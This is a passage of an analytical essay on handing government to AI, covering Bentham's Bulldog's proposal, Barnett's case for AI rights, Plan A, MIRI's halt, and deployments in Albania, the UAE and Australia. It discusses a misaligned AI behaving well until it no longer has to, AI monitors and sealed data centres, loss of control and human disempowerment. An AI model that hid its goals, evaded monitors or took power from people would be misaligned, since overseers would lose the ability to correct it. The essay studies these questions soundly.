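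The first two conditions are in tension. Bentham's Bulldog wants AI that sometimes holds moral views people reject. Yet if a system recommended something that horrified everyone, its developers would need to know whether it had discovered a moral truth or had bad values. They could hardly settle this by asking the system, because the better it was at arguing, the less its arguments would help them decide.

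None of the six conditions covers who controls the AI. A company could build a system that passed every test and then retrain it to serve the company. Bentham's Bulldog discusses power grabs separately and suggests an international project to build the systems that will govern. Alternatively, governments could act only on plans that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all accept, while outside investigators look for collusion. This would make it harder for one company to seize control, but the investigators would have to keep watching as long as anyone could alter the models.

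### Whether people should keep a veto

A more cautious state could let AI make proposals that people could block. Bentham's Bulldog accepts this as a temporary stage. He notes that in chess, a person and a computer together could once beat a stronger computer. But he thinks that in the long run, a human veto would help no more than letting a complete beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's moves.

An example shows when he is right. Suppose an AI government proposes 1,000 measures, of which 950 are good and 50 are bad. A human council judges each one correctly 80% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. The council blocks 40 bad measures and 190 good ones. If a bad measure does as much harm as losing a good one, the country would do better without the council. The veto is worth having only if a bad measure does more than 4.75 times as much harm.

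If the council judges correctly only 60% of the time, it blocks 30 bad measures and 380 good ones, so its veto is worthwhile only if a bad measure does almost 13 times as much harm as a good one does good. The case for a general veto therefore weakens as AI becomes more capable relative to people. But a beginner who blocks Carlsen can lose at most one game, while a government that gave an AI system permanent control of the army might lose its chance to correct any later mistake. That damage could easily exceed 13 times the usual benefit of a good measure, which favours keeping a veto over the few decisions that nobody could reverse.

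### Barnett and the aristocrats

Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote the essay on the inevitability of full automation, defends a loss of human power without requiring AI to be especially wise. In a reply to Beren Millidge's *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, he finds reassurance in the decline of the landed aristocracy, which Millidge had used as a warning. Eighteenth-century aristocrats could in theory have tried to halt the Industrial Revolution and might have kept their dominance for several more decades. But they were individuals with different interests. Many probably gained from industrial reforms, and some became industrialists. Over time, Barnett argues, they came to care more about other people's welfare than about the rank of their class.

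Barnett's two main predictions are that people will probably lose their dominance over the world, even under strict rules meant to keep AI under control, and that most individuals will benefit as AI joins the economy. He has also said elsewhere that AI systems are more likely to seek legal rights, take jobs and trade than to overthrow governments. He claims that sophisticated AI systems with goals of their own should count as people and deserve a share in the future, just as human children do. He acknowledges that this view is extremely unpopular but expects it to gain support.

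The predictions could be right and the moral claim wrong. Losing power to AI may be both certain and bad, as most people think death is. Someone could also accept that some future AI systems will deserve rights and still doubt that the transition will be peaceful, or that most people will gain from it.

The comparison between AI and children is weaker than it looks. Parents give up control of society as they grow old, and their children get a turn at running it. AI could take control from people who are still in their prime, and their children would never get a turn. Children also don't have to be sophisticated to deserve their place. If AI systems deserve a share of power because they can suffer or have interests, someone has to show that they have these traits, and a machine that pursues goals effectively might have no experiences at all.

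Besides their fortunes, the aristocrats also kept the ability to work, trade and vote after they lost their dominance, and their labour was as useful as anyone else's. Under full automation, people would have little bargaining power as workers, and if AI systems held most of the votes, they would have little as voters. The English villagers who lost the use of common land through enclosure are perhaps a closer comparison. England led the Industrial Revolution and its economy grew enormously, but that was little comfort to families who had lost their grazing land.

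Most people approve of the aristocracy's decline because power passed to peasants and workers, who had always had as good a claim to it. The comparison supports Barnett's conclusion only if AI systems have a similar claim, which is the point in dispute.

Millidge's *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* draws a different lesson, recommending that people keep a monopoly on long-term planning and prevent AI systems from copying and supporting themselves independently. It would allow AI agents to do limited tasks under human instructions. In his interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud mentions aristocrats and also kings, who began with absolute power and ended as figureheads. A king can keep his palace and be well off, but he no longer governs if he signs whatever his ministers send him.

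Duvenaud replied to Barnett by asking whether he was proposing "complete, advance capitulation to whoever takes over". Anyone can approve of a new ruler by adopting the ruler's values, but by that reasoning people could learn to be happy with anything. Duvenaud also asked whether AI systems would include people in their moral circle, and saw no guarantee that they would if people didn't seem to care themselves. This is slightly unfair to Barnett, who favours AI because he thinks it will have the qualities that make people matter, not simply because it will win. But Barnett has also described morality as something people choose, and if it is, he can't show that someone who chooses loyalty to humanity is mistaken.

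Kulveit objects in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that the founders of Mechanize treat AI systems as morally worthy merely because they have goals, and so regard the demise of humans as "not a big deal". He also thinks Barnett used to make much the same forecast but drew quite a different lesson from it. The first objection overstates Barnett's view. Barnett has written that human extinction would be a terrible outcome for everyone alive at the time, and that he would not accept a 40-percentage-point rise in extinction risk in exchange for a cure for ageing. However, his concern for humanity covers the people who exist now and gives little protection to future generations who might have governed themselves.

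### Good decisions and the right to rule

An AI government could make excellent decisions and still have no right to make them. The philosopher David Estlund examines the same problem for human experts in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He accepts that some people know better than others how to govern, but denies that this gives them a right to rule. He argues that such a right needs a justification acceptable from all reasonable points of view, and that reasonable people disagree about who the experts are.

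This is a serious problem for Bentham's Bulldog's tests. He suggests asking professional philosophers whether AI is better at philosophy than they are. A Catholic farmer or a socialist nurse could reasonably deny that philosophers are the right people to ask, especially since philosophers disagree with each other about the answers.

In his 2016 article *The Threat of Algocracy*, John Danaher adapted Estlund's argument to algocracy, or government by algorithm. Danaher argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them, and that both become harder as governments rely on complex systems. A society could resist such systems and give up their benefits, or it could try to help people keep up with them. He doubts that either would succeed without sacrificing other things people value. His worry applies even if AI never holds office, because an official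 who cannot follow a system's reasoning cannot explain the resulting decision to the public.

Bentham's Bulldog thinks democracy may be valuable only because it tends to produce good decisions. He points out that countries already exclude children from voting, and that nobody thinks people who know nothing about cancer should have a say in which treatments scientists develop. But children get the vote when they grow up, while adults under an AI government would not outgrow their exclusion. In the cancer example, doctors and researchers pursue an aim that patients share, and patients can still refuse treatment. Bentham's Bulldog wants AI to choose aims as well, and expects people to oppose many of its most important decisions.

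Bentham's Bulldog also appeals to the number of digital minds that might exist, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated could be a quadrillion times the number of people. If AI would look after those minds better than people would, a handover might benefit billions of them for every person who lost a vote. Even someone who saw only a one-in-a-million chance of that many existing would have to weigh an expected billion of them against each person. That is a reason to take their welfare seriously, but the same reasoning would justify seizing power by force. Bentham's Bulldog doesn't propose that, so he needs a principle of respect for consent that holds however many minds would benefit.

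Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that people would not be free under a superintelligence even if it were perfectly benevolent. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican theory, in which one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without having to answer to them. A kind owner may never mistreat a dog, but the dog is free only as long as the owner likes. Citizens can live freely under a government because they can challenge its decisions and, in the last resort, overthrow it. They could not overthrow a superintelligence, so they would depend on its goodwill. Sparrow concludes that concern for freedom is a strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence.

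Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's argument would also give people reason to hope that God does not exist, because nobody could remove God from power either. Anyone who would welcome a perfectly good God must therefore reject one of Sparrow's premises, unless God differs from a friendly superintelligence in some relevant way. Luck also notes that Pettit once wondered whether only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain a state free of domination.

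One relevant difference is that God is good by definition in the account Luck uses, whereas people would have to judge an AI system by tests that could be wrong. A believer could therefore consistently welcome God and refuse to be ruled by a machine. Luck's argument still shows that Sparrow needs to weigh the loss of freedom against whatever people would gain. A country losing millions of people to war or disease might reasonably accept a ruler it could not remove.

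### Representatives whom voters cannot dismiss

Bentham's Bulldog compares handing power to AI with representative democracy, in which voters already let other people decide for them. The comparison holds for some arrangements. One option he discussed with Forethought was electing AI representatives, such as a "President Claude". An AI president that served four years, explained its decisions and could lose the next election would have roughly the same claim to office as a human one.

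The comparison fails if voters cannot dismiss the AI. Bentham's Bulldog thinks an early handover should ideally be reversible through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention. But voters could use that right in practice only if the state kept training people to run the tax office and command the navy, and kept some essential systems out of the AI's control. These measures would sacrifice some of the speed and efficiency that made the handover attractive.

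Giving AI systems the vote would create a different problem, because they could greatly outnumber people. Eight billion people voting alongside 800 billion digital minds would cast about 1% of the votes. Bentham's Bulldog sees this as a consistent application of liberal principles, since refusing digital minds the vote would exclude far more beings than the handover would. That is a strong point if digital minds have interests, but a company able to copy minds could create voters who shared its opinions.

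People could consent to a handover in a referendum, which would give an AI government a better claim to rule than one that took over unnoticed. Their grandchildren would not have voted on it. The same is true of every constitution, but later generations can usually amend a constitution, while changing an AI government might require the AI's consent.

### Keeping what is near

For those who remain unpersuaded, Bentham's Bulldog suggests dividing the universe, with people fully controlling the solar system and a large share of resources, and AI deciding what to do with the rest. He thinks this could satisfy both sides, because most people care mainly about what happens near Earth, while nearly all resources are very far away. He accepts that people would keep making moral mistakes nearby. He also admits that many would be horrified if AI filled distant space with vast numbers of minds whose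 lives were barely worth living.

Under this compromise, people would keep everything they now call government, since parliaments, courts and benefit offices are all on Earth. But Earth is where rapid technological change would first demand quick and difficult decisions. A human government that refused to delegate those decisions to AI would face the dangers that Bentham's Bulldog wants AI to prevent, while one that delegated them could lose real authority over the only region the agreement reserved for people. The AI systems would control almost everything else, so the agreement would last only as long as they chose to honour it. People would need the same evidence of alignment before signing it as before a complete handover.

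## The argument for slowing AI down first

Gathering evidence that an AI system is aligned takes time, and people who want to slow AI down believe the present pace leaves too little. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, makes this case in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026. His median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. He thinks that if developers are still racing each other then, they will more likely than not lose control of their systems.

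Kokotajlo doubts that a few months of extra testing would prevent this. A misaligned system that understood its situation could behave well until it no longer had to, so developers cannot rely on trial and error to find the fault. They may also need to abandon a training run and start again with a different design, perhaps several times. He thinks even a decade would probably be too short for human researchers working alone. A decade might be enough if they first built trustworthy AI researchers and then ran a billion of them at a hundred times human speed.

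He fears loss of control most, but he also worries that a country about to fall behind might start a war, and that one to three companies could take over most of the world's work. Like Kulveit and colleagues, he also fears that governments would care less about citizens who were "just mouths to feed".

### An extra year or two

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asks for much less time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, he argues for an extra year or two. He wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the companies to coordinate how fast they advance, and countries to cooperate. An open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, also made a moderate appeal that July.

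A two-year delay would move Plan A's default date for superintelligence from 2030 to 2032, within the same American presidential term. Kokotajlo would consider this too short, but he supports some modest first steps. For example, a government could require AI companies to use 80% of their compute for serving customers, leaving 20% for research and development. Customers could keep using current AI models while companies developed new ones more slowly.

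### How Plan A would work

Plan A would gain its ten years by having the United States and China ban any rapid intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves faster and faster. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, locate existing chips, and move those to licensed data centres that each side could inspect. Each country would still regulate its own companies, and other countries would join later.

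AI companies would have to publish how they train their models, including their alignment methods, though customers' conversations would stay private. Outsiders could then check what values a company was giving its systems, and competitors could catch up. The proposal is meant to bring several companies in several countries to a similar level, so that no single one can dominate.

The deal also needs a way to reverse the growth in compute, which would continue while the deal lasted. Otherwise, if the deal collapsed, a new race could start with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before. Each country would give its rival the means to destroy any data centre built after the deal. This could be a remote switch, or the data centre could be in a third country, where destroying it would be less likely to start a war. Kokotajlo's examples are American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese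 ones in Canada.

Both countries would raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities until the mid-2030s, when they would pause and put their expert-level systems to work on alignment. As Astral Codex Ten explains, the plan does not assume that these systems are trustworthy. They would run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor everything they did. If researchers still had not solved alignment, the pause could continue.

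Scott Alexander gives several reasons for not planning a slower course from the start. Treaties tend to break down, a hidden project could eventually catch up, and better technology might let people train dangerous AI on equipment small enough to hide. He adds that a long wait prolongs other dangers that AI might help reduce, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. He concludes that the countries should get what they want from the deal within a decade or two.

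### Rapid growth during the slowdown

Even under this slowdown, the economy would change faster than it ever has. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a broadly sympathetic review, the countries in the deal keep AI-run industry in monitored economic zones and let their stock of robots and compute grow no more than fourfold a year. In 2032 the United States may have 80 million robots and as much compute as 5 billion H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs about 10^15 operations a second, so the total is 5 × 10^24, roughly 500 times the world's AI compute in 2025. Permits are so scarce that a company pays around $200,000 for each robot it runs.

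American output grows by a little over 80% a year from 2033 to 2039, which would make the economy about 60 times as large in seven years. *Plan A by AI 2040* considers this rate too high and guesses 30% to 60%. Even that would make the economy 6 to 27 times as large over the same period.

In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036 or 2037. The rest live on a citizens' dividend, a regular payment funded by economic growth. Accounts differ on how large the dividend is at first. *Plan A by AI 2040* mentions $45,000 in 2032, while Astral Codex Ten has it starting at $25,000 in 2033 and reaching $1.6 million in 2035. People would be well off on any of these amounts.

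They would also depend on the state in the way Kulveit and colleagues warn about. Plan A's safeguards against this are competition between many AI companies and public knowledge of how each one trains its systems. These would make it harder for one company to manipulate an election, but they would not restore the state's old reason to look after its citizens.

### Who would hold authority in 2040

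Plan A ends with the handover described earlier, in which AI systems take the sovereignty layer of government and people keep the policy layer. Scott Alexander argues that once AI is fully aligned, the remaining dangers come from people, who might break the deal, cheat or start a nuclear war, so he wants aligned AI to have the final say over those matters.

The split may be hard to maintain. An AI system that refuses to launch missiles for a coup has to judge whether an order is part of a coup or a lawful use of force, and in a crisis that can be the main political question. A president whose orders to the army depended on the system's judgement would hold much less authority than the phrase "policy layer" suggests.

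In the scenario, the AI systems start an intelligence explosion soon after the handover, though Alexander says this is mainly for the sake of the story and that they could wait until 2100 if they needed to. Superintelligent systems then work on open questions in philosophy and help human governments plan humanity's future in space. A co-author of the scenario, replying to a reader under the AI Futures Project announcement, wrote that by this stage "we should mostly be handing off to the AIs".

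Plan A therefore leads to much the same outcome as the proposal by Bentham's Bulldog. It differs from a race mainly in how much people would know about the AI systems before handing them power, and in how many companies and countries would help shape them. Some of its supporters would prefer a slower handover. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected responses in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, says he would, and reports the same of the authors and of Richard Ngo, who helped improve the scenario.

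### Objections to Plan A

The most common objection is that superintelligence is not coming soon, so there is nothing to slow down. The journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote that he hardly knew where to begin, because people who think superintelligence would be almost all-powerful and people who disagree are baffled by each other's intuitions. Mowshowitz disagrees with Lee about the forecast but accepts that anyone who shares Lee's view should oppose Plan A. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the plan would impose intrusive inspections to prevent something at least decades away.

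Other critics accept the forecast but doubt the deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the deal has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning after its release. American regulators want to ban this because they test a model's safety before release, and the model could later learn something dangerous. Chinese regulators think it is fine. The American president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that binds both countries. The critic doubts that either government would let the other cripple its economy without first agreeing on rules for such disputes.

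One of the scenario's authors replied that the AI Futures Project team had debated how much structure to impose, would gladly adopt a better structure, and believed that even a loose arrangement would be better than none. This is a reasonable defence of the deal as an outcome, but it does not answer the critic's point about adoption. A government can agree that the loose arrangement would be better than a race and still refuse to be the one that takes the risk.

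The same critic doubts that China would feel it needed a deal. The author conceded that China would have less reason to sign if it expected to catch up, but added that the United States would then have more reason to sign.

Surveillance is another worry. The plan would set aside compute equivalent to 100,000 H100s worldwide on which companies would be guaranteed to keep no record of customers' requests. Another 100 million H100s' worth would have weaker protection, and 100 billion would have none. Only about a millionth of all compute would therefore have the strongest protection, while people would be using AI to run businesses and plan election campaigns. A government that could read their requests would know its opponents' strategy.

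The author answered that government and corporate abuse would be harder to prevent in a race, when fewer companies would be at the frontier and the public would know less about how they trained their systems. The author also said the plan would still work with much more private use and without its ban on releasing advanced models for anyone to run, but accepted that the two governments might start with Plan A and drop its privacy rules later. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says the plan would consider limits on consumer hardware only if production seemed likely to reach about twice its current level.

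Some critics doubt that officials could slow research even if both countries wanted them to. Plan A aims to make most progress come from more compute, which inspectors can count, and to hold back better algorithms. In the discussion under the announcement, one participant imagined an American agency of 200 people trying to enforce this. In this scenario, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about making its model smoother to use. The model also seems to have become cleverer, but the agency is busy with complaints about biased models and an ocean data centre that harms fish. By the time it acts, companies in Europe and America have copied the method. The participant guessed that such regulation would slow progress by no more than half.

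Compulsory publication was meant to help slow algorithmic progress, since a company gains less from a discovery it has to share. Romeo Dean, who helped write the plan, has since accepted that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation. That makes the example of the overworked agency more troubling for the plan.

Tom Davidson, another critic, fears that the deal could make matters worse if it failed, because the extra compute would make an intelligence explosion much faster. *Plan A by AI 2040* relies on destroying new data centres to prevent this. It considers this danger smaller than Davidson does, because researchers would know more about alignment by then, which might matter more than speed.

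The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does. He defends the plan as better than the alternatives, so it matters how it compares with a stricter halt.

### A halt until AI is safe

Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a good future that he has seen, but doubts that it would work. He expects people and AI systems working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He thinks an honest inquiry would probably conclude that nobody can build a safe superintelligence with anything like today's methods, and that people would be unlikely to listen. He mainly hopes that Plan A might produce evidence alarming enough to make governments stop altogether, an alternative that the scenario calls Plan S.

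Scher and colleagues at MIRI have drafted an agreement for such a halt, with two thresholds for the number of operations used to train a model. Countries would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and allow those between 10^22 and 10^24 under monitoring. An H100 chip working at 40% of its top speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so ten of them would reach the lower threshold in about a month, and a thousand would reach the upper one in the same time. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4 in 2022, about twenty times the upper threshold. The ban would therefore stop companies from training new models on that scale.

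By contrast, the chips that Plan A allows the United States in 2032, also running at 40% of top speed, could together perform 10^24 operations in half a second.

A limit on training operations weakens as training methods improve. If researchers made training three times as efficient each year, after five years a run of 10^24 operations would achieve what had once taken about 2.4 × 10^26, well above what was used to train GPT-4. The draft therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify, for example by finding a way to train powerful models on scattered computers that inspectors could not track.

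Under Plan A, researchers would publish much of the work that this agreement would forbid. One reader of the announcement asked for similar restrictions, arguing that AI has advanced largely because researchers gave their discoveries away. One author replied that such restrictions would have benefits but would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks. *Plan A by AI 2040* raises the problem of enforcement. In its scenario, AI research under Plan S becomes as taboo as human cloning, but the line between permitted and forbidden computing research would be much harder to draw, so governments would probably need intrusive surveillance to enforce it.

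Another reader suggested controlling hardware rather than ideas, by destroying many AI chips, the factories that make them and the machines that equip those factories. If the agreement then failed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild, and could use that time to revive it. The author who replied thought this might be as good as Plan A or better. The author's main concern was that a hidden project with 100,000 chips could give its owner a decisive lead in a world without AI, though it would matter little in a world full of it.

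Scher and colleagues say the halt they propose might have to last decades, because the field is immature and nobody understands well how large neural networks work. They do not say in their agreement that people should go on governing once it ends.

The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on dangers from advanced technology, adds public support as a condition. *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) describes the group's appeal for a ban on superintelligence until the technology is reliably safe and controllable and has public support. People could therefore turn down a superintelligence that every expert considered safe because they did not want to live with one.

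### Tools instead of rulers

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the institute, comes closest to a plan for preventing government by AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he proposes that people build AI tools but refuse to build systems that are at once general, autonomous and highly capable. He would allow AlphaFold, which is highly capable but works only on proteins; driverless cars, which act on their own but can only drive; and chatbots, which can discuss almost anything but need not act without being asked. He would limit compute and impose strict legal liability on developers to keep anyone from combining the three properties.

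Narayanan's rule is that today's agents can have only two of three similar properties. This is a technical limit, which engineers may overcome. Aguirre wants a legal limit that would remain even if they did.

The proposals thus differ in what would end the restraint as well as in its length:

| Proposal | What would end the restraint | Who would govern afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| *We Must Pace the Frontier* | The passing of a year or two | Left open |
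| Plan A | Strong evidence of alignment, perhaps around 2040 | AI has the final say over force; people keep everyday policy |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Safe methods of development, perhaps after decades | Left open |
| The Future of Life Institute's appeal | Safety, control and public support | Left open, but the public could refuse superintelligence |
| *Keep the Future Human* | No planned end | People, with AI as a tool |

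People who object to AI government because the AI might be misaligned have reason to support any of these plans that would last long enough. But for people who object to being governed by machines at all, most of the plans would only delay the outcome. Plan A's success would be bad for them in one respect, because convincing evidence of alignment would remove the argument for the delay.

Even Aguirre's proposal would leave a gap, because AI could come to govern without anyone building the kind of system it would forbid. The drafting system in the disability benefit agency is neither general nor very autonomous, yet it can hold real authority over claims. Other narrow systems could do the same for tax, policing or bank loans.

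The same could happen during a halt. Kokotajlo expects that AI frozen at today's capabilities would still change the world over the next twenty years about as much as the internet did. Ministries would spend those years learning to use it, and a limit on training runs would not stop them from letting it decide. A country that wanted its officials to keep governing would also need rules about how decisions are made, such as a minimum time that officials must spend on each file and a duty to decide some claims without seeing the system's draft.

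## How much AI decides today, and whether human oversight holds

Albania has given an AI system the title of minister, and the United Arab Emirates wants AI agents to take part in half of its federal government's work by spring 2028. Neither government has yet shown that AI makes its important decisions. The clearest evidence that officials can lose real authority to machines comes from older, much simpler systems and from experiments in which people check a machine's work and miss its mistakes.

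### Albania's AI minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped Albanians use a government website. According to Kosovo 2.0's *Diella* (2025), a presidential decree that September authorised Prime Minister Edi Rama to create a virtual ministry, and he put Diella in charge of public procurement. It was the first AI system to hold a cabinet post. Rama promised that public tenders would become completely free of corruption.

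The title suggests the highest of the four steps of delegation, at which AI holds office. But Rama also said, in remarks quoted in El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (2026), that his government was delegating only the fast processing of data, not final decisions. Even that had hardly started a year later. In September 2026, ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026) reported that Diella had no building, staff or budget, and that the government had never named a person legally responsible for Diella's decisions. The head of Albania's procurement agency told reporters that the project was still in development and officials had only just finished its technical specifications.

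The government still describes AI in procurement mostly as a plan. On 7 October the economy minister said that its use would begin that autumn, according to Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026). On 17 November Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, according to Kokonozi's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026). Gjoni is to handle a range of procurement tasks alongside Diella. In the speech, quoted in Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, Rama added that anyone with doubts would be able to check the whole process by hand, and admitted that this differed from his first proposal. If he keeps that promise, losing bidders will have something to appeal against.

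IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors have accused senior officials at the state agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. Nobody has found signs that anyone used Diella itself for this. But even an incorruptible minister can still enforce rigged criteria. A legal scholar interviewed by El País describes Diella's purpose as spotting irregularities among bidders and checking whether they meet the requirements. If an official writes a road tender so that only his cousin's company qualifies, a system that checks bids perfectly will reject every other company, and the official will have chosen the winner without touching the evaluation. The person who writes the criteria then has more real authority than the minister, whether the minister is human or not.

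### The Emirates' targets

The UAE has announced plans that go further. In April 2025 its cabinet set up a Regulatory Intelligence Office to build a database that links federal and local laws to court rulings and public services. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, AI will track the effects of laws, regularly suggest changes and make lawmaking up to 70% faster.

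People would still enact the laws, so the system would be advising or drafting, the first two steps of delegation. But proposing changes also influences which problems a government notices. At the promised speed, a bill that used to take ten months would take three, and critics would lose most of their time to object. The country's parliament, the Federal National Council, can only advise, so oversight depends largely on how closely ministers and their staff read what the system proposes.

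In April 2026 the cabinet announced a broader plan to run half of government services with AI agents within two years. The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, writing that AI now "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time". Officials approved the detailed strategy only in November, seven months into the two years. According to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid* (2026), the strategy covers half of government operations, services and procedures and includes training for 80,000 federal employees. The government also approved FedAI, a shared platform on which ministries can run their agents. The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026) describes the platform as enabling AI to manage processes "with little human intervention".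 That would be the third step, in which AI decides within delegated powers.

It is unclear what meeting the target would mean. A ministry with 100 services could let agents answer questions about 50 of them while officers still made every decision, or it could let agents approve and refuse applications in those 50, and both would count as half. A finance executive interviewed in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* considers 50% achievable if it means services that AI assists, especially simple, high-volume ones. The executive sees trust and accountability as obstacles to fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. The minister who chairs the project has said that agents make people more capable and do not replace them, according to Zawya's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services*.

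Another target is to improve the quality and accuracy of the government's output by 90%. If 80% of a ministry's letters are correct now, accuracy cannot rise by 90%, though the ministry could remove 90% of the errors and reach 98%. Without a baseline and a definition, outsiders will not be able to tell whether agents are accurate enough to be given more authority.

The incentives may matter more than the percentages. The prime minister has said that the government will judge performance partly by speed of adoption, and an official who regularly takes decisions back from an agent would look slow on that measure. His cabinet ministry and the Presidential Court, which have each set themselves a target of 75%, also give prizes for the best agents. A two-year deadline adds urgency, which in Aghion and Tirole's model leads superiors to check less, even before any rules are written about who decides.

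### Advice that becomes a decision

Ordinary officials and legislators have been using AI with less publicity. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law Isn’t Necessarily a Terrible Idea* notes that the UAE is joining a number of countries that already use AI to write legislation. In 2023, the council of the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre unanimously passed an ordinance on stolen water meters, and the councillor who introduced it revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written the text. The other councillors could have amended it, but they had no reason to read it differently from any other bill.

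A worse case occurred at the US Department of Veterans Affairs in 2025, when an engineer from DOGE, the government's cost-cutting team, used an AI model to find contracts that the department could cancel. ProPublica obtained the code and reported that the program sent the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract. The model also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. It marked more than 2,000 contracts for possible cancellation. The department said that staff reviewed the list before acting, and it cancelled at least two dozen of the marked contracts. The model only gave advice, which is the lowest step of delegation. But staff who review only the contracts a program flags never see the wasteful ones it missed, so even when they review carefully, the program determines which contracts they consider.

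In January 2026 Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, began a trial in six states in which private companies use AI to screen requests for certain treatments. Only a licensed clinician may refuse a request. However, the companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves, so they profit when their clinicians refuse more requests, and they have little reason to give clinicians time to question the software. To find out who decides, Medicare could compare how often clinicians overrule a recommendation to refuse with how often patients win on appeal. If clinicians almost never overruled the software and patients often won, the clinicians would be doing little more than signing off on its recommendations.

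### Errors that officials left standing

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows how much harm a simple rule can do once officials stop checking it. The scheme looked for welfare overpayments by spreading a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and comparing the result with the income they had reported each fortnight.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and lived on benefits for the other half. She earned A$26,000 that year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. She correctly reported no earnings while on benefits, but the system calculated that she had failed to report A$1,000 in each of those 13 fortnights and issued a demand for repayment. The debt stood unless she could find old payslips to disprove it.

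Before the scheme, officers had investigated about 20,000 such discrepancies a year, often by asking employers for records. Once it began, the department sent out up to 20,000 letters a week. In 2021 a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had already agreed to settle by refunding money, cancelling debts and paying compensation, and in 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

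The system's arithmetic was simple enough for a school pupil to follow, so complexity does not explain the officials' failure. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging had no proper basis in law. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the appeals tribunal, ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. The department accepted those rulings without appeal but kept sending letters to everyone else. Better training for junior reviewers would not have fixed this, because people in the system had already noticed the error, and nobody with the power to stop it acted until a court case forced the government to concede in November 2019.

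The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved closer human review. For years, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and often demanded that they repay everything they had received. It used a self-learning model to choose claims for officers to examine, and a nationality other than Dutch raised a claim's risk score. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that officers had to review the high-scoring claims by hand but got no information about why the model had picked them. The score therefore gave them a reason to look for fraud but no way to judge whether the suspicion was fair. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

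In both countries, the decisions came back under human control after parents, journalists, lawyers and judges had fought for years. That counts against the strongest fears that humans will lose control permanently. But in both cases, people outside the agency could still understand what the system had done.

### What reviewers catch

Lawmakers usually respond to such scandals by requiring a person to review the machine's output. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies that do this. Green concluded from earlier research that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that requiring it can make matters worse because an agency can defend a faulty system by pointing to the human in charge. He proposed requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show by experiment that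 their oversight method works before they rely on it.

More recent experiments mostly support his pessimism. In a 2025 study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one that was fair. Under European law, professionals like these are supposed to catch such faults. However, the applicants were invented, so no real job or loan was at stake.

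Training may not be enough either. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training in using AI. They all diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot, but for one group the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group scored 73% on average, against 85% for the doctors who received sound advice. The trial was small and involved no real patients, but the doctors knew the subject well and could ignore the chatbot.

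Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave at the Wharton School reported similar results with reasoning puzzles in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). Their three experiments had 1,372 participants, who could consult an AI assistant that the researchers had secretly set to answer correctly or wrongly. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same however reliable the assistant was, someone who never checked its answers would gain on average whenever it was right more than 37.5% of the time:

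25p − 15(1 − p) > 0, so p > 0.375.

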